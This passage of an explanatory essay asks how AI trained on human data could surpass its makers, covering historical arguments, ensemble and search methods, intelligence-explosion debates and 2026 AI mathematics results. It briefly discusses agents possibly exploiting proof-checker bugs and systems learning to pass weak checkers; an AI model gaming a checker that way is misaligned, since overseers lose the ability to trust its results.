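| R1-Zero | Pretraining text | Problems with answers that a program can check | Correct answers in the right format |
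| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text | A programming language | Solving puzzles, and setting hard ones |
| Self-play pretraining | None in training, some for choosing settings | A tiny programming language | Programs that help the learner improve |

People also designed the networks and the training methods in every case. AlphaZero's network applied the same small filters across the whole board, which suits Go because a pattern of stones usually works the same way wherever it appears. Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards on small models before choosing one.

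Machines could take over some of these jobs. Evolution in software has rediscovered gradient descent, and self-copying programs have appeared without any reward, though they became better only at copying. People's role in providing the hardware is harder to replace. Each of these systems ran on chips that people had made and powered, so even a machine that learned nothing from human writing would still exist because of people.

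## How a made intelligence could exceed its makers

A machine that owes its existence to people could still become more intelligent than they are, as Hinton expects. How hard that would be depends on which makers it has to exceed:

- The programmers. None of the engineers behind IBM's Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but their program did in 1997.
- The average author of the training text.
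- The best expert in each field.
- Humanity working together, with all its specialists and libraries.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, calls a system human-level if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must do better, on almost any problem, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit matters because the experts could otherwise pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

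### Old arguments that a machine can't outdo its maker

Several old arguments imply that a machine can't exceed its programmers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines surprised him all the time. He thought Lovelace's objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Typing in the rules of chess doesn't teach a programmer the best move in every position. Turing also suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and teaching it, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside. Lovelace was right that every step follows from the program,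 but this doesn't limit how good the results can be.

In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued against an old principle, defended by Descartes, that a cause must contain at least as much perfection as its effect. Ashby's machine would get its variety from a random source and keep whatever led to wins. Its designer would have to know what counts as winning, but not how to win. He showed that such a machine could outplay its designer in principle, though a purely random search would take far too long for anything as complicated as chess. Ashby (1956) generalised the argument. Producing possible moves or answers is easy, he argued, but selecting the right ones is hard, so a machine that does some of the selecting amplifies its designer's intelligence.

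John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, worked on a related puzzle in the late 1940s. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a full plan of it as well as the tools to make it, so it ought to be more complicated than what it builds. This is true of factories, but animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations their descendants may become more complicated.

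Von Neumann's solution was a machine with four parts. A constructor builds anything that a written description specifies, a copier duplicates descriptions, a controller runs the two in the right order, and the fourth part is a description of the other three. The constructor follows this description to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and the copier then duplicates the description for the new machine. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, much as a cell copies its DNA. If someone adds the plan of an extra part to the description, the offspring will have that part and pass it on too.

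Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He had no exact measure of complexity and could not say where the threshold lay. His design shows that a product need not be simpler than its maker, but something still has to supply useful additions.

### Wiener and Samuel

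In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that his checkers program could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than he did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used such programs in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation* to argue that machines can escape some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both useful and dangerous. A player can work out in advance every possibility in noughts and crosses, but chess and checkers have no such complete theory, and Wiener pointed out that war and business don't either. A designer in these fields can supply only an incomplete way of judging positions, so the machine may be able to improve on it.

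Samuel published a refutation a few months later. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He was mostly writing about aims. His program had only the goals he had specified, and he thought Wiener was treating machines as if they had intentions of their own. But Wiener was right about skill. Samuel had put in a procedure for learning, and running it made the program good enough to beat him.

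### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a precise version of Samuel's slogan. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* some data about it, and *Y* anything that a computer works out from *X* alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

Here *I*(*X*; *W*) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to show whether a number plate has a 3 or an 8, no software can recover the digit from it, though software may produce a clearer image by guessing. By the same reasoning, a model trained only on human writing can't contain more information about the world than the writing does.

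The theorem is correct, but it counts information as available even when nobody has worked it out. For example, anyone who knows the number 8,051 already has, in this sense, all the information about its two prime factors. Finding out that they are 83 and 97 adds no information, though most people would say they had learned something. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the two factors is so hard that much of online security has relied on that difficulty.

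Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the work into account. They consider every program *P* that can model some data *X* within a fixed amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimises

length of *P* + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*X*)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The bits in the second term still look random to that learner. Random letters have almost no epiplexity because they have no patterns to learn.

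By this measure, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated every cell 48 times based on its state and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first under three different rules. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under another, they made no progress because the results looked random. Under the third, they kept improving throughout training, so there was a lot to learn. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation doesn't always produce anything worth learning.

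A learner may also need abilities that the source of its data never used. In Sutskever's example of the detective novel, the model has to work out the culprit from the clues, but the author can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each of the others. The researchers showed a model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do. Finzi and colleagues use such results to argue against the view that AI trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence.

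These experiments are small, and epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. The original inequality also still holds, so, as with self-play, computation can't supply facts about the world that are missing from the data. But a system that can make its own observations is not limited to the original *X*.

### Averaging out mistakes

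The simplest way to do better than your sources is to combine many of them. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ<sub>*k*=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−*k*</sup> ≈ 98%,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785.

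| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The judges have to make their mistakes independently. If all 101 learned from the same bad textbook, the majority will be wrong wherever the textbook is wrong. Voting also makes a wrong answer more likely if the judges are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question, as the last column shows.

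A language model can have the effect of such a vote without anyone organising one. It learns how often people give each answer, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses between them. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players make a good move, 30% make one blunder and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and blunders 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it almost always chooses the most common move, which is the good one.

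Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess to train three small models, one only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

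With the temperature near 0, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500. The first was nearer 1,450 on the graph, still 450 points above the best players it had learned from. A player with that lead scores about 93% of the points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in the idealised setting they analysed, a model that simply copies its experts' proportions cannot outperform the best of them, so a low temperature is essential.

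Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

The third model did not exceed the 1,500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player is not just an error-prone version of someone rated 2,000. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, although they could measure this only in common positions, mostly near the start or end of a game. But none of the models got much beyond 1,500, so they might also have been limited by the small network, which had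 to track the board position without being given it.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their model exceeded a crowd of weak players by removing mistakes, which is no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert. Strong players would still beat it easily.

### Combining knowledge that no one person holds

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work from mistakes to gaps in knowledge. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts different sets of true and false beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who were right about a fact gave the same answer, while those who were wrong gave many different ones.

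People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote would favour the wrong answer. A model can still do well if experts write more about their subject than other people do. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model got almost everything right. This is roughly how a chatbot can be competent in both cryptography and international law when few people are. The result also suggests that models will do worst on subjects where people who know little write the most.

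Harder questions need facts from two experts. One might know which company a woman works for and another where that company is based, but neither alone could say which city her employer is in. A model with a billion weights was trained on 80,000 two-step questions that single experts could answer. It then correctly answered 34% of new questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

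Scientists have made discoveries by combining facts that were already known. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have thicker blood. The two groups hardly cited each other, and nobody had put their findings together. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave his idea some support. The AI proof of Erdős's problem in May 2026 came about in a similar way.

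Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. A model can surpass any one expert by combining what many people know, but to discover something that doesn't follow from what people have written, it needs a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones.

### Search with a reliable checker

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof that it could never have produced. In such cases a system can generate a lot of candidates and keep the ones that pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

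1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 5,000.

This depends heavily on the checker. In the table, we assume that one attempt in 1,000 is right and that the checker passes every right answer but also some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers that the checker passes | Passed answers that are actually right |
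|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

If only one in a thousand candidate answers is right, a checker that passes every right answer and catches 99% of the wrong ones will still pass about ten wrong answers for each right one. The rarer right answers are, the more reliable the checker has to be. A system trained to pass a weak checker may also learn to make the mistakes that the checker misses.

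Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, is an example of discovery by checking. It used a language model to write short programs that construct cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. Another program counted the points and rejected invalid sets. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest that mathematicians had found was 496. Recognising such a set did not require knowing how to construct one. AlphaEvolve works in a similar way, and AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to score the result.

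More computing power alone is not enough. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that most progress comes from searching better. Learning from human text helps, as it did for R1-Zero, because the model then produces right answers often enough for search to find them.

Easy checks exist mainly for proofs and programs, and even program tests miss many bugs. A new drug needs trials on people, which take years. Nobody has a quick test for a good constitution or an important research question. We should therefore expect machines to outdo the best experts first where checking is easy and reliable, and much later, if at all, where people can't agree on what makes an answer better.

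### Speed and number of copies

A system could also exceed humanity even if no single copy were cleverer than a good expert. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than 20 years, while a trained model can be copied to another machine within minutes, along with everything it has learned. Copies can also pool what they learn by sharing weights. A million copies of a model as good as a typical researcher, each working ten times as fast, would do ten million years of research work in a year. By UNESCO's count, the world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018.

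Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly such a workforce could grow. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Multiplied together, this gives

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. If it continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, more than one for each person alive. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a given task would fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a thousand in ten years. Genewein and colleagues stress that these trends may not last, and that the most useful future models may need much more computing than today's.

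More copies don't always produce better thinking. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among 101 of them corrects fewer errors than a vote among the independent judges Condorcet assumed. Giving copies different instructions or letting them specialise may help, since human organisations get much of their strength from members who know different things. But Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

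### Machines that improve machines

All of these advantages could grow if machines took over AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

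Good's argument shows that an ultraintelligent machine could outdo people at designing its successor, but not how much better that successor would be. Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a generation that is 10% more intelligent than the last should be able to design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. How intelligent later generations become depends a great deal on whether the thesis is true.

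| Gain from each generation to the next | Intelligence after 10 generations | After 25 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then each gain a tenth smaller than the last | 1.9 times the start | 2.5 times | Levels off at about 2.7 times |
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 11 times | Keeps growing |
| 10%, then each gain a tenth larger than the last | 4.4 times | About 2,700 times | Grows faster and faster |

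All three begin with the same gain, so someone who saw only the first step could not tell which of them was under way.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that gains will probably shrink. Chalmers supported his thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, saying that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

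Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. Fast growth also often slows down. A 1960 paper fitted a curve to world population that would reach infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues accept this but doubt that it would hold back artificial researchers as much. If the computing available to run them grew tenfold a year, their number could grow 18-fold in about 15 months. They concede that this calculation covers only the thinking, because researchers of any kind still have to run experiments and wait for the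 results.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is that the slowest steps limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast but the remaining tenth stayed the same, the whole process would be only ten times faster. AI research includes long training runs, and new chips need factories that take years to build. His fourth reason is physical limits, such as the heat a chip can get rid of. These two objections seem strong against an explosion that takes days, but weaker against one that takes several years. Even a tenfold increase in the speed of research would be an enormous change.

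Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Whether progress looks slow or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad is right that the lack of a natural unit of intelligence is a problem for anyone who predicts a machine "1,000 times more intelligent" than a person.

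He argues only against sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude, and grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Machines could still exceed the best experts, or even humanity as a whole, through the slower mechanisms above, without an intelligence explosion.

Researchers at the leading companies now take the possibility seriously. Genewein and colleagues think that even if AI systems were no better than people at AI research, their speed and numbers would plausibly make them important to it. They consider evaluation among the most plausible obstacles. Self-improvement needs a reliable way to tell whether each new system is better, and nobody knows how to test general intelligence well once it exceeds our own. Like the search with the 99% checker, an AI that tried to improve itself using a faulty test might accept mostly changes that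 made it worse. Genewein and colleagues don't predict an explosion, but they say they can't rule out accelerating progress.

In September 2026 Hinton gave a stronger warning in a paper he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and more than a dozen others, all in a personal capacity (reported in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They say that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. According to the paper, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

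These figures show that AI is taking over the work quickly, which Good's argument requires. They don't show how much faster the research is going, since a lab could automate most of its programming and still spend its time waiting for experiments. To settle the disagreement with Thorstad, researchers would have to measure whether each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by more or by less than the one before. Nobody yet has a scaling law that predicts, from the early stages of self-improvement, where it will level off, but Genewein and colleagues would like to derive one from such measurements.

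## Where machines have passed people and where they have not

By December 2026, AI systems had answered mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, including one open since 1859. But that autumn the best models still fell short of what one research organisation expects from its own staff. Much of this contrast arises because AI systems can search for answers where a computer can reliably check them, and a computer can check a proof but not a judgement about which research matters. Some results don't fit this explanation.

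### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are. It gives about 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. It implies that for any number *x* above about 2,700, the error is less than

√*x* × ln *x* / 8π,

which comes to 550 when *x* is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the idea in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In the wording of Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, all the function's "non-trivial zeros" lie on a single line in the complex plane.

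In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the full Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it made progress on a related question, raising the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that human experts have since worked through it.

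On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov used functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, an idea from calculus that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge got two new ideas to work together in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the matching situation for whole numbers.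 This led the pair to theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would take the place of one repeated zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a million numbers. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. The August attempt gives him some support, since a bare request produced only a partial result. But Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result connected with Stepanov's method. Claude did not have that result in August, so the earlier attempt doesn't show what a bare request would produce now.

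### How people checked a proof nobody had read

Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
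- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two versions and found them identical.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Using several proof checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, which Breitner wrote, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

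People still don't understand the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that experts cannot make sense of Alpöge's short outline. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI's doesn't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true whatever one calls the code, and other mathematicians can now rely on it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that explaining the theorem is a separate job still to be done, and no program can check whether an explanation is good.

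### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic's next major result, only five pages long, concerns transformations that preserve addition and scaling, such as rotations and stretches. In a space with finitely many dimensions, such a transformation always keeps some line in place if the coordinates can be complex numbers. For example, when a flat plane makes a quarter turn, every ordinary line through the centre moves. But the turn sends the complex vector (1, −*i*) to (*i*, 1), which is *i* times the original, so the line through that vector stays in place.

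With infinitely many dimensions this can fail. One example is the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite total, with a transformation that moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. No line stays in place, but the set of all lists that start with a zero does, because each of them still starts with a zero afterwards. Such a set is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every transformation of this space that stretches lists by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero list alone and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every converging sequence inside it.

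*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) shows how badly specialists have gone wrong on the problem. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations without invariant subspaces in more general spaces. For the space described here, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew their proof when someone found a gap within days. Enflo posted a paper in 2023 that also argued for yes.

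The answer is no. An internal research version of Claude found a counterexample on 14 November 2026. It builds a transformation as the limit of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite-dimensional block. Nine days earlier, Claude had read a construction that OpenAI published in October for a related but easier problem. OpenAI's version keeps the blocks apart using projections that commute with the transformation, meaning that the order in which one applies the two makes no difference. This could not settle the harder problem, because if *P* is such a projection and *T* is the transformation, then

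*T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*),

so *T* sends everything in the range of *P* back into that range, which is therefore an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small disturbances, which left no such subspace.

Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and helped Claude improve the writing. The result came with a Lean proof, but Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced each definition back to Mathlib and found that the statement does match. The auditors also ran the proof through three checkers. As a control, they removed the word "closed", which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation, so in this case people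 can follow the idea as well as trust the result.

### Linear programming

Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with the flour, eggs and oven time it has. Each limit rules out some plans, and those that remain form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. If there is a best plan, it can normally be found at a corner. The simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner and is usually fast, but nobody had found a version that is fast on every problem. Other methods are guaranteed to be fast, but the number of steps they take can grow with the number of digits in the data.

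On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that removes this dependence on digits. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes it as the answer to one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI's AI solved the other by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*), and Lean verified the proof. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of such a shape.

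The two results are consistent. Some shapes have corners so far apart that no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method quick from every starting corner, so a method that is guaranteed to be quick must do something other than follow edges.

### Counting the failures

These are the most striking successes of a very productive few months, and companies have little reason to publicise the problems their systems couldn't solve. AlphaEvolve is a useful exception because its users reported every attempt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. One of the mathematicians said an expert might have got any single result in a few months.

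The amount of human help also varies widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So AI seems to need an expert guide for the hardest problem, but not for mathematics in general.

Even in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, someone still has to find out whether it answers the right question and whether anyone has answered it before. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the matching paper announced. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, 14 were already in earlier papers.

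### An ordinary day's work

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so most of that 17-point gap comes from something the benchmarks don't measure.

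The models did best on a data centre analysis task, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks they tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness is serious because a model that can't pick out its best draft gains little from writing more.

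Epoch's study covers one organisation with its own habits and expectations. A capable new employee might also need a while to meet those expectations, though employees do learn them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement more directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and the researchers compare its choices with experts' labels on 92 such pairs. Guessing would match the experts 50% of the time. In August the best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

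Even the 60% is uncertain, because the test had only 92 pairs. It means about 55 right answers, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. The sample is too small to show that judgement is getting worse, but the gap between 60% and 77% is hard to dismiss as luck. There is also no sign that the models' large gain in mathematical ability between August and November improved their judgement.

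*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed at tasks the company's researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without any help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

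Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these percentages don't come from a fixed test. The true progress since March was greater than the figures show if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, but smaller if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

### How far a good check explains the pattern

| Work | How someone can check it | How the machines did |
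|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A program checks every step | Solved problems that had defeated experts |
| Monitoring training runs | Faults often show up in the measurements | 79% success |
| Writing code that serves models | Run it, then test its output and speed | 25% success |
| Epoch's research tasks | An expert grades them by hand | Below the standard for employees |
| Choosing between research proposals | Ask experts, who often disagree | 60% at best, against 77% for people |

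The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that machines do best where answers can be checked easily and reliably. A proof checker can reject any number of bad attempts, and developers can use its results as a reward in training. They have no such reward for research judgement. If people match the experts' labels only 77% of the time, a system trained on those labels would learn a lot of noise.

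Agents failed three times out of four on the serving code, even though programmers can test such code fairly easily. One possible reason is that the code has to work with a large existing system, and much of what a programmer needs to know about that system may not be written down. In mathematics, a few sentences can state a problem completely. Proofs have both a good check and a complete problem statement, while Epoch's tasks seem to have neither, so these results can't show which matters more. Tasks with only one of the two would help to show this, and the serving code is weak evidence that a good check alone isn't enough.

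The Riemann proof also shows the limits of checking. Lean could confirm the finished argument, but it could not have shown in early October that theta lifts were worth trying. A system that relied on Lean alone would have faced the same sparse reward as a beginner at StarCraft, so Alpöge and Claude had to use intuition to find their way to a proof. A proof settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous question in computer science, would be just as easy to check in Lean, but the problem was still open in late November.

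### Which makers the machines have passed

Few of the engineers who built these systems could have produced any of the major proofs, nor could the average writer of the training text. The invariant subspace result went beyond what even the best experts had achieved, and some of them had been convinced of the opposite answer. AlphaEvolve surpasses individual experts in breadth. A specialist could have found each of its improvements, but no specialist could have worked on 67 problems in so many areas at once.

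It is less clear whether any of these results surpasses what humanity can do working together. Nobody had solved the invariant subspace problem, but only a small community ever worked on it, not the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. The Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate because it attracted far more effort over 167 years, but there a mathematician and a machine went beyond everyone else together. Genewein and colleagues' definition also requires success on almost any problem, and the same generation of models has yet to surpass one competent employee on Epoch's tasks.

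Forecasters were badly wrong about how quickly machines would advance in mathematics. Mowshowitz shows that in July 2026 forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, although he notes that many of them don't update their numbers often. Anyone who takes machines' weak results on judgement as a lasting limit could be making the same mistake.

### What human text contributed

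Every system in this section started from human writing, and the proofs depend heavily on it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People developed the theta lifts, Stepanov's method and the Mathlib library that the formal proof depends on. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the AI behind the May 2026 Erdős result used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he would not credit the solution itself to any person.

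These results show that a system which learns from human text can know more than people do. They provide almost no evidence about systems that learn without it. Such systems have mastered board games and proved elementary theorems from axioms, but none has come near research mathematics. A machine that worked its way up from the axioms to the zeta function alone would have to invent most of the concepts that Claude could read about. It would also have to decide which ones were worth pursuing, a kind of judgement that current models seem to lack.

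Machines show one early sign of becoming less dependent on people's discoveries. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an OpenAI result, and Claude's invariant subspace proof adapts another OpenAI result. In both cases, a system built on mathematics that a different company's AI had produced only weeks before. Tomasello's ratchet, in which each generation starts from the last one's improvements, has therefore begun to operate between machines, although people started it and still choose most of the problems.

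## Whether training counts as evolution and whether a mind needs a selective history

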